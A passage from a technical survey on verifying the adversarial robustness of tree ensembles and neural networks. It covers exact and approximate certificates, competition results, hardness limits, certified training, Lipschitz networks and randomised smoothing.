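The same ensembles had been trained to resist ℓ∞ changes, but the exact ℓ0 method showed that changing one feature, with no limit on the size of the change, was enough to leave 96% of the breast-cancer records and all of the diabetes records misclassified. For images of the digits 1 and 5, the figure was 4.5%.

### Keeping thresholds apart

The set-cover ensemble is hard because many trees test the same feature, so one change affects all of them. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues prevent this during training in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023). In their large-spread ensembles, thresholds for the same feature in different trees are more than 2R apart, where R is the largest change to be checked. A feature that moves by at most R can then cross thresholds in only one tree.

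For example, suppose R = 2 and three trees split the same feature at 10, 12 and 17. The thresholds 10 and 12 are too close, because from a starting value of 11 an attacker can fool the first tree by lowering the feature or the second by raising it, but not both. The thresholds 12 and 17 are far enough apart, because no starting value lies within 2 of both.

Attacks on different trees in a large-spread ensemble use different features, so they do not interfere. If the trees decide by majority vote, the verifier computes each tree's radius and combines the smallest ones needed to flip a majority. Suppose five trees all vote "no", and flipping each requires changing one feature, by 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9 respectively. Flipping the first three changes the majority, so the ensemble's radius is 0.7 in ℓ1, 0.46 in ℓ2 and 0.4 in ℓ∞. The result is exact if the true radius is at most R. If the true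 radius is larger, the verifier certifies robustness only up to R.

Boosted trees have unequal scores, so the attacker must weigh the effect of each change against its size. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues (2024) show in *Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* that ℓ∞ verification still takes linear time for large-spread ensembles, because the attacker can choose the best reachable leaf in each tree independently. The problem is NP-hard for ℓ1 and ℓ2, even for stumps that each use a different feature, because these can encode knapsack. Rounding approximates the ℓ1 and ℓ2 radii as closely as desired, again up to R.

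They also state that the ℓ0 problem is NP-hard, but the proof does not establish this. It represents a number s by s separate features, and s can be exponentially larger than the number of digits needed to write it. Their own algorithm solves the ℓ0 problem in polynomial time, because its table needs only one column for each possible number of changed features.

Ordinary forests do not meet the large-spread condition. In the 2023 experiments, any two trees from the same forest violated it, so Calzavara and colleagues moved thresholds apart as well as removing trees. When training boosted trees, they block thresholds too close to earlier ones. The table shows how these restrictions affect accuracy and robust accuracy, which is the share of test inputs that the ensemble classifies correctly under any ℓ∞ change of size up to R. It gives ranges where the verifier for ordinary ensembles ran out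 of time on some inputs.

| Data | Type | R | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, large-spread | Robust accuracy, ordinary | Robust accuracy, large-spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 2 and 6 | voting | 0.015 | 99% | 99% | 62–72% | 94% |
| Clothing | voting | 0.015 | 96% | 92% | 50–52% | 89% |
| Malware | voting | 0.015 | 98% | 88% | 78% | 88% |
| Web spam | voting | 0.0006 | 94% | 85% | 81% | 82% |
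| Digits 2 and 6 | boosted | 0.03 | 99% | 99% | 75–95% | 97% |
| Clothing | boosted | 0.015 | 97% | 97% | 47–89% | 88% |
| Web spam | boosted | 0.0008 | 99% | 99% | 61–97% | 96% |

The voting ensembles in the table have 101 trees. On the malware data, an ordinary forest of 25 shallower trees also reached 88%, so the condition removed all the benefit of a larger forest. The boosted ensembles lost no accuracy in ℓ∞ and up to three percentage points in ℓ0 and ℓ1. The ℓ0 condition is especially strict. No two trees may share a feature, because a changed feature can take any value.

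Verification was much faster for the large-spread forests. On the 101-tree digit models, the verifier for ordinary forests left 166 test images undecided even with ten minutes for each, while the large-spread verifier settled every image in less than a second. But the large-spread verifier was slower for boosted trees on the same digits with R = 0.01, taking 13 seconds for 500 images compared with one second for the ordinary verifier.

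### Recent verifiers

The time needed to verify ordinary ensembles exactly remains unpredictable. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports that verification took between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the data set, and that the time grew exponentially with the size of the model. Boosted trees were faster to verify than random forests but less robust. The models also differed in depth and number of trees, so the comparison does not show which type is inherently easier to verify.

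Other recent work studies which features can change a decision. The clique method works for any box of inputs, so it can already check whether freely changing one pixel of a given image can alter the result. In *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles*, Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) ask whether there is any input whose decision can be altered by changing a chosen set of features. They prove that this problem is NP-hard and encode it as linear inequalities over 0-1 variables, with a setting that trades precision for speed. *Quantifying Sensitivity for Tree Ensembles* (2026) measures how sensitive an ensemble is by combining symbolic descriptions of its parts.

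## How far certificates fall short of the true radius in measurements

A certificate bounds the robustness radius from below, and an attack bounds it from above. If an attack finds a change of size 0.06 and a verifier certifies 0.02, the certificate's approximation ratio is at most 3. The true radius could lie anywhere between these two numbers, so the gap could come from a loose certificate, a weak attack, or both. Finding out requires an exact solver, and exact solvers compute radii reliably only for small networks.

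### Exact radii on small networks

Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, computed radii by bisection with Reluplex. Their network classified handwritten digits with 97% accuracy and had fewer than 100 hidden neurons, 24 per layer. For each of ten test images and each of the nine wrong labels, they looked for the smallest change that produces that label. Each search started from a change found by the Carlini–Wagner attack, a standard gradient method, and narrowed the range to 0.001. They repeated the experiment on a second network with adversarial training, which trains on attacked images. The table gives averages over the cases in which Reluplex finished:

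| Training | Norm | Cases finished | Attack | Exact | Average improvement over the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ordinary | ℓ∞ | 38 of 90 | 0.042 | 0.038 | 12% |
| adversarial | ℓ∞ | 81 of 90 | 0.211 | 0.193 | 12% |
| ordinary | ℓ1 | 6 of 90 | 1.94 | 1.73 | 35% |
| adversarial | ℓ1 | 64 of 90 | 6.44 | 6.36 | 6% |

The attack usually came close to the smallest change that flips the label, but in many cases that change was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the attack found, because gradient descent had stopped at a local minimum. When Carlini and colleagues moved the starting point slightly towards the nearest input with a different label, the attack found that input, but random starting points helped little.

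The finished cases are not a representative sample. On the ordinary network, the attack's average ℓ∞ distance was 0.042 for the finished cases and 0.063 for all 90, which implies about 0.078 for the other 52. The exact values therefore come mostly from inputs with small radii, and the attack may be less accurate on the rest. Carlini and colleagues also compared the 35 cases that finished on both the ordinary network and the adversarially trained one. Adversarial training raised the average exact radius from 0.039 to 0.165, a factor of 4.2, so it enlarged the radius itself and did not merely defeat one attack.

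Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2019) used mixed-integer programming for the same task. For an unstable neuron with input z between l and u and output y, this approach adds a variable s that must be 0 or 1:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u × s, y ≤ z − l × (1 − s)

These constraints force y = z when s = 1 and y = 0 when s = 0. Allowing s to take any value between 0 and 1 gives exactly the triangle relaxation, so the relaxation differs from the true network only in dropping the requirement that s be 0 or 1. α,β-CROWN still uses a mixed-integer program for smaller networks.

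Marro and Lombardi compared exact distances with the pooled results of seven attacks, on small networks for handwritten digits and for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. The attacks overestimated the exact distance by 2.04% to 4.65% on average. The error was also predictable, with an average R² above 0.99 between estimated and exact distances. Correcting the attack's distance could therefore give a good estimate of the radius, but not a certificate, because an average error on sampled inputs does not bound the error on any other input.

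On digit networks of similar size, Weng and colleagues found exact radii 2.5 to 3 times as large as those Fast-Lin certified. So for small networks, most of the gap between a fast certificate and a good attack comes from the certified radius being smaller than the exact one.

### Branch and bound

Branch and bound can close this gap. If the first bound doesn't settle the property, the verifier picks an unstable neuron and splits the problem into two cases, one where the neuron's input is at least 0 and one where it is at most 0. The neuron is linear in each case, so it no longer needs the triangle relaxation and the bounds tighten. The verifier drops each case whose bound proves the property and splits the others further, until no cases remain or it finds a counterexample.

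For the five-node cycle, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 5, but the true maximum is 4. Suppose the verifier splits on the sign of x_1 − x_2, then of x_2 − x_3, and so on around the cycle. The first split leaves the bound at 5. Once two neighbouring differences have the same sign, the bound falls to 4. For example, if x_1 ≥ x_2 ≥ x_3, the two differences add up to x_1 − x_3, which is at most 1. Only cases with alternating signs need more splits, and signs can't alternate all the way around a cycle of five. The verifier completes the proof after 10 cases, fewer than the network's 30 linear regions.

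The number of cases can still grow exponentially. If a network adds up k separate cycles, the bound reaches 4k only when every cycle's share falls to 4. The same order of splits then produces 10^k cases, unless the verifier detects that the cycles are independent. With ten cycles, the network has only 50 inputs and 100 neurons but requires ten billion cases.

Choosing which neuron to split carefully can shorten the search. Davis (2026) tested lookahead, which tries possible splits before choosing one, and found consistent speedups in the verifiers α,β-CROWN and Marabou. A verifier can instead split the set of inputs. Anderson and colleagues show that a suitable finite partition eliminates the linear relaxation's error, but that finding the two-part split that reduces the error most is NP-hard. They therefore choose the split that minimises a worst-case bound on the error, for which they have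 a formula.

Tighter relaxations reduce the need for splitting. *(DNN)^2* (Rosen, 2026) tightens the standard semidefinite program (SDP) by requiring certain entries of its matrix to be nonnegative. The resulting bounds were consistently tighter than the standard SDP's and often matched the exact solution. To handle larger problems, the method searches over a factorised form of the matrix. This search could stop at a suboptimal solution, so a separate procedure then tries to prove that the solution is globally optimal.

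### Competition results

The annual verification competition tests larger networks but doesn't measure radii. In each instance, a verifier must decide within a time limit whether a property holds for a given set of inputs, often all changes to one input up to a fixed size. An answer shows whether the true radius is above or below that size, but not by how much.

In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 2,575 of the 2,699 instances in the main track, or 95%, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. This share depends heavily on the choice of benchmarks, since 1,080 of the instances concern sentence classifiers with only 128 hidden neurons. All but one of the 124 failures came from three sets of image classifiers. The table shows α,β-CROWN's results on these and some other benchmarks, including two from the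 secondary track:

| Networks | Parameters | Proved | Violated | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 433 | 647 | 0 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Fully connected image classifiers | 0.6–1.1 million | 22 | 131 | 27 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 100 | 29 | 71 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 137 | 38 | 25 |
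| Small vision transformers (secondary track) | 68,000–76,000 | 125 | 0 | 75 |
| VGG-16 image classifier (secondary track) | 138 million | 17 | 1 | 0 |

Results on the collision-avoidance networks show how much exact verification has improved. The original runs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2025, three tools settled all 186 instances with a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

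The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. α,β-CROWN settled every instance for VGG-16, where some properties allow changes to only a single pixel, but left more than a third of the instances open for transformers with fewer than 80,000 parameters. The solved shares of 64.5% for CIFAR-100 and 87.5% for TinyImageNet are for images that are harder than typical, because the benchmark designers removed those that plain CROWN could certify.

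One benchmark consists of networks that encode random 3-SAT formulas with up to 100 variables, much like the networks in the hardness proofs. Three tools solved all 100 instances, so such encodings are not necessarily hard at this size.

The transformer benchmark includes only instances where a strong attack with 1,000 restarts found no violation and CROWN-style bounds were too loose to prove the property. α,β-CROWN then proved 125 of the 200 properties and found no violations. So in at least 62.5% of the instances, no violation existed for the attack to find, and the gap came from the weakness of the simpler certificate. The other 75 may include violations that both the attack and the verifier missed.

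Weak attacks are much less reliable. SobolBox, a tool that samples a network's outputs and refines the extreme ones, reported that 795 of the 1,080 sentence-classifier properties hold. α,β-CROWN proved 433 and found violations of all the others, so at least 362 of SobolBox's answers were wrong, even though these networks have only 30 inputs.

Verifiers also certify false properties. In 2025 the α,β-CROWN team supplied a benchmark of 50 false properties, with counterexamples deliberately hidden from standard attacks. Their tool found a counterexample to each one, but two other verifiers, NeuralSAT and CORA, certified 12 and 18 of the properties. On CIFAR-100, the verifier NNV reported 190 of 200 properties as proved, far more than α,β-CROWN. For large networks, NNV can use a statistical method that gives only probabilistic guarantees. When Kaulen and colleagues allowed a tolerance of one millionth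 in checking counterexamples, 19 of NNV's 190 answers were wrong.

The 2026 competition had 13 tools and 3,373 instances in its main track. SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool that runs an attack and then linear bounds without splitting, came ninth. Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with the AI coding agent Claude Code, came second.

### Perturbation size, training and network shape

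For a fixed network, larger changes loosen the bounds. Suppose a neuron's input is z_0 at the centre of the region and can move by up to r in either direction. The neuron is stable while r is at most |z_0|. Beyond that, the triangle relaxation's largest overestimate, −ul/(u − l), becomes

(r² − z_0²) / (2r)

For z_0 = 1, this is 0 at r = 1, 0.75 at r = 2 and about 1.9 at r = 4. Larger changes also make more neurons unstable. But once the allowed change is well above the true radius, an attack usually finds a violation quickly. The hardest cases are sizes somewhat below the radius, where the property is true but fast bounds can't prove it, and sizes just above it, where violations are rare.

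How a network is trained can matter more than its size. Ladner and colleagues report how often α,β-CROWN timed out on networks with certified training, which keeps fast bounds tight. Each row covers 10,000 test images, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

| Images | Largest ℓ∞ change | Network | Accuracy | Verified accuracy | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | standard width | 83.5% | 66.0% | 6.6% |
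| CIFAR-10 | 2/255 | wide | 85.4% | 60.3% | 14.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | standard width | 57.2% | 35.5% | 1.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | wide | 57.7% | 34.6% | 1.3% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | standard width | 41.2% | 27.8% | 2.4% |
| TinyImageNet | 1/255 | wide | 41.9% | 28.4% | 4.0% |

On CIFAR-10, timeouts were rarer for the larger changes. The larger changes were tested on different networks, and training for larger changes probably constrains a network more, which makes it easier to verify but less accurate. Carlini and colleagues' results on digit networks are consistent with this, since Reluplex finished 38 ℓ∞ cases on the ordinary network and 81 on the adversarially trained one.

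On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, widening the network more than doubled the timeouts, so the results don't show which network is more robust. The standard network's true robust accuracy is between 66.0%, if none of the images that timed out are robust, and 72.6%, if all of them are. The same range for the wide network is 60.3% to 74.6%.

There is less evidence on depth, and it is older. In 2018, Weng and colleagues measured an approximation ratio for Fast-Lin that grew by about a fifth from two layers to three. The 2025 competition results are not broken down by depth. For large networks, no exact radius is available for comparison, so a growing gap between attack and certificate could come from weaker attacks or looser certificates.

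The certified radius can also depend on how a network is written. The tool ReluSplitter rewrites a network so that stable neurons become unstable, without changing the function the network computes. Every true radius therefore stays the same, and any loss in the certified radius comes entirely from the verifier's bounds. In 2025, α,β-CROWN settled 78% of a benchmark made of rewritten networks and their originals, and no other tool settled more than 35%.

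## Which promises of near-optimal certificates can be kept

Unless P = NP, no verifier can quickly certify a radius close to the true one on every ReLU network. Developers can still make narrower promises about a single input, a restricted kind of network or a modified classifier.

### Four statements that can't all be true

1. P ≠ NP.
2. The verifier is sound, so its certified radius never exceeds the robustness radius r0.
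3. It runs in polynomial time on every ReLU network and input.
4. Its certified radius is always at least r0/α, where α is a factor that the hardness theorems rule out.

If the last three statements were true, the verifier could distinguish the two cases of a gap reduction and so solve 3-SAT in polynomial time, which contradicts the first statement. The excluded approximation factors include every factor below 255 for ℓ∞ changes to ordinary digital images, and exponential factors when inputs have an unlimited range.

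Each kind of verifier gives up at least one of the statements:

| Verifier | Sound | Polynomial time | Guaranteed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, with no time limit | yes | no | 1 |
| Complete, with a time limit | yes | yes | none |
| Interval, linear or semidefinite bounds | yes | yes | none for general networks |
| Estimates based on attacks or sampling | no | yes | none |
| Methods for a restricted class of models | yes | yes | yes, within the class |

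Giving up soundness alone doesn't help. If an estimate is guaranteed to be within some factor of the exact radius, dividing it by that factor gives a sound certificate whose ratio is at most the factor squared. CLEVER, a score that Weng and colleagues found to be close to the exact radius on small networks, therefore has neither soundness nor a guaranteed ratio. Randomization doesn't help much either, because a fast verifier that satisfied both conditions with probability at least 2/3 on every input would imply that NP lies in BPP.

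### "Trained networks are not gadgets"

The theorems do not show that trained networks are hard to verify. Soltanalian proved that hardness persists under random noise on the weights, but explicitly does not claim that typical trained networks are hard. Still, a guarantee for trained networks has to rely on a property that they share and that a proof can use. The known guarantees for ReLU networks rely on properties such as very few inputs, or a single hidden layer with no negative output weights. An ordinary image classifier has thousands of inputs, several layers and weights of both signs. No published property seems to cover such networks and also guarantee a useful ratio.

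Recent work has ruled out narrow layers as a candidate. Hardness holds at width 4 for ReLU networks, and Bournez and colleagues prove that approximate verification is NP-hard at width 6 for a family of other activation functions.

Another approach is to replace ReLU with a polynomial. *Robustness Verification of Polynomial Neural Networks* (2026) treats verification of such networks as finding the nearest point on the decision boundary. A network with one hidden layer that squares its inputs computes a quadratic polynomial. For these networks, the algorithm of Awasthi and colleagues guarantees an ℓ∞ ratio of order √(log n) for n inputs, and a semidefinite program finds the ℓ2 radius to any fixed accuracy. A second squaring layer raises the degree to four, and deciding whether a polynomial of degree four is ever positive is NP-hard.

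Capping the number of neurons makes exact verification polynomial-time in theory, but even a network of 100 neurons can require up to 2^100 linear programs, more than any computer could solve.

### "The measured gap is small"

Suppose a verifier certifies a radius of 0.02 for an image, and an attack finds a change of size 0.03 that flips the decision. Anyone can check the attack by running the network on the changed image, so the certificate's approximation ratio is provably at most 0.03/0.02 = 1.5. If another attack finds a change of size 0.025, the limit drops to 1.25. *Adversarial Frontiers* (2026) notes that taking the smallest change found by several attacks on each input can give a tighter result than any single attack.

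No theorem rules out such a ratio, because it applies to one input and is known only after both computations have finished. But the theorems imply that, unless P = NP, any fast verifier and any fast attack will give a large ratio on some networks.

The same method works for output bounds, since the output at any input in the region is a lower bound on the maximum. For the five-node cycle, one input with output 4 shows that the triangle relaxation's bound of 5 is at most 25% too high. A better search narrows the gap. *E-Globe* (2026) uses nonlinear optimisation instead of an attack and reports gaps below 0.005 on 100 CIFAR-10 cases, while the gaps for projected gradient descent often exceeded 0.2.

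*Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (2026) compares certified radii with radii found by optimisation on a task with rotated digits. Over 82 inputs, the radius found by optimisation was on average 3.4 times the certified radius, and mostly between 2 and 5 times. This average may understate the gap because it leaves out 18 other inputs for which the search reached its limit, and their ratios could be much larger.

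A benchmark can still support a statistical promise. If the measured ratio is at most 1.5 on all of 1,000 randomly drawn images, then with 95% confidence it is at most 1.5 for at least 99.7% of images drawn the same way. This guarantee does not cover images from another source or a different network.

### "The bound is optimal"

A bound can only be optimal among a stated set of alternatives. The triangle relaxation is the best convex relaxation of each individual ReLU, but the bound it gives can be far from the best bound for the whole network, a gap known as the convex relaxation barrier. Optimality also depends on the shape of the input region, since linear bounds designed for ℓ∞ boxes lose precision on ℓ2 balls. Chiu and colleagues show that their correction for this loss is essentially optimal when the ball is centred at zero.

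The best worst-case factor doesn't guarantee a tight bound either. According to Aaronson, OpenAI proved the Unique Games Conjecture in October 2026. Given that result, no polynomial-time algorithm can have a better worst-case factor for maximum-cut networks than the Goemans–Williamson program unless P = NP. Yet the program's bound for the five-node cycle is 4.52, while the exact maximum, found by checking all 15 possible cuts, is 4. Similarly, a high "attack optimality" score in *Adversarial Frontiers* doesn't guarantee that an attack is close to the true radius, because the score compares the attack only with a chosen pool of others.

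### Training networks that are easy to certify

Certified training adjusts a network's weights so that a verifier's bounds become tight. Ideally, training would minimise the loss at the worst input within the allowed change, but finding that input is as hard as verification. Adversarial training uses an attack instead, which underestimates the worst loss, while interval propagation overestimates it. Many current methods combine the two, for example as

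(1 − λ) × (loss under attack) + λ × (loss from interval bounds)

Intervals are the loosest bounds available, but they work better in training than tighter relaxations. De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, attributes this to their relative smoothness and continuity. Reducing λ raises ordinary accuracy and, up to a point, certified accuracy. Past that point, the network quickly becomes impossible to certify.

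Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, replace the attack loss with a term that trains the network to imitate an adversarially trained "teacher" with the same architecture. They certified the results with α,β-CROWN:

| Images and ℓ∞ change | Network | Accuracy | Correct under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | teacher | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0 |
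| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | certified training | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | teacher | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | certified training | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | teacher | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0 |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | certified training | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |

On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the true robust accuracy of the new network is between 65.1% and 68.4%. The teacher's could be anything up to 72.4%, so the table doesn't show which network is more robust. Certified training lowered accuracy by 9.5 percentage points at 2/255 and by 20 points at 8/255, but it reduced the uncertainty about robustness to a few points.

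The verifier ran on only ten images for each teacher and certified none of them within 1,000 seconds. De Palma checked 500 images for similar teachers, and the certified share was 1.2% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255 and zero at 8/255, but 17.4% on TinyImageNet.

These results each cover one perturbation size, so they don't give an approximation ratio for the radius. Certified training also doesn't guarantee in advance that the bounds will be tight on the trained network.

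### Networks with a small Lipschitz constant

A designer can also build every layer so that it never increases the distance between two inputs. The usual method combines orthogonal weight matrices, which preserve ℓ2 lengths, with activation functions whose slope stays between −1 and 1. The product of the layers' Lipschitz constants, which was more than a thousand times too high for some ordinary networks, is then at most 1.

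Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), in *Lipschitz Thinking*, give the certificate for a classifier with several classes. If the list of scores has Lipschitz constant L in ℓ2, the certified radius is

(highest score − second-highest score) / (√2 × L)

The factor √2 accounts for one score falling while the other rises. With L = 1, a lead of 0.2 certifies a radius of 0.14, or about 36/255, after a single run of the network. Training has to enlarge these leads, because otherwise the certified radii are valid but close to zero.

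Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled this design to two billion parameters. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Images | ℓ2 change | Accuracy | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 36/255 | 85.0% | 73.2% |
| CIFAR-10, with generated training images | 36/255 | 92.7% | 81.7% |
| ImageNet | 36/255 | 57.0% | 41.2% |
| ImageNet, trained for larger changes | 1 | 41.0% | 22.4% |

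An ℓ2 change of 36/255 is small, equivalent to altering one colour value of one pixel by 14% of its range. On ImageNet, training for changes of size 1 lowers accuracy by 16 percentage points. The approach also works for ℓ∞. In a comparison by Melis and colleagues, SortNet, another network with Lipschitz constant 1, has a certified accuracy of 40.4% on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, higher than every ReLU network listed.

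For two classes, the certificate equals the true ℓ2 radius if the difference between the scores is the distance to the decision boundary. Brau and colleagues call such models signed distance classifiers. Where the difference changes more slowly than the distance, the certificate is smaller than the true radius.

Approximating the radius within an exponential factor is still NP-hard when every layer's Lipschitz constant is at most 1. In the 3-SAT network with a distant fallback, suppose each input appears in at most k terms. Multiplying all terms and the fallback by 1/√k stops the first layer from increasing ℓ2 distances, and the maxima and minima in later layers never increase them. This scaling doesn't change where the output is positive, so the radius stays the same.

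The design also excludes standard transformers, because their attention layers multiply parts of the input together and have no finite Lipschitz constant. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

### Randomised smoothing

Randomised smoothing certifies a new classifier built from the original one. The smoothed classifier adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to each input value and returns the class that the original network predicts most often. Let p_A be the probability of that class and p_B the probability of the runner-up. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) gives the standard certified ℓ2 radius:

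R = σ/2 × (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal number is below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, the radius is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64.

Moving the input by a distance d moves all its noisy copies by d. With two classes and a given p_A, the leading class loses the most votes if a flat surface perpendicular to the movement separates the classes. Its probability then falls to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − d/σ), which reaches ½ when d = σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A).

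The formula uses only the probabilities, so it applies to any network, as *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) emphasises. In practice a verifier has to estimate these probabilities by sampling. The software examined in *The Geometry of Randomized Smoothing on Feasible Sets* (2026) uses the simpler radius σ × Φ⁻¹(p_A), with p_A replaced by a lower bound on it. When p_A exceeds ½, this radius is never larger than R, but it can be much smaller. For σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.6 and p_B = 0.2, it is 0.13, while R is 0.27.

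The number of samples also limits the certified radius. If all of 1,000 noisy copies get the same class, then p_A is at least 0.993 with 99.9% confidence, and the radius is 1.23 for σ = 0.5. If all of 100,000 copies get the same class, the radius rises only to 1.91.

Early smoothing certificates were valid but loose. According to *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (2026), Cohen and others gave the first provably optimal one in 2019. It is optimal among certificates that use only the class probabilities, because its radius equals the true robustness radius when the classifier has a flat boundary. For other classifiers, the certified radius can be far smaller than the true one.

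For example, suppose the original network assigns class A to 90% of the input space, in stripes much narrower than σ, and class B to the rest. Then p_A is about 0.9 everywhere, so the smoothed classifier always outputs A and its true radius is infinite, but the formula certifies a radius of only 1.28σ. The original network's output changes within the width of a stripe, so the certificate gives no bound on that network's radius.

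### Wording for a verifier's documentation

The first claim in the left column would imply P = NP. The others leave out a condition that makes the version on the right true.

| Not justified | Justified |
|---|---|
| "Certified radii are within 10% of the true radius on every ReLU network, in polynomial time." | "Every certified radius is valid in exact arithmetic. It may be far below the true radius." |
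| "The certificate for this image is near-optimal." | "No change of up to 0.02 alters the decision, and we found one of size 0.03 that does. The certified radius is at least two-thirds of the true one." |
| "Our semidefinite certificates are always at least 56% of the true radius." | "This holds for the ℓ∞ radius at the zero input of networks with one hidden layer, no biases and no negative output weights." |
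| "These are the tightest possible bounds." | "No convex relaxation that treats each ReLU separately gives a tighter bound." |
| "The verifier settles every property within an hour." | "The verifier settles every property given enough time and memory. After an hour it may answer 'unknown', which does not mean that the network is unsafe." |
| "Smoothing proves that your network is robust up to 0.64." | "With 99.9% confidence, the smoothed classifier keeps its decision for every ℓ2 change below 0.64." |
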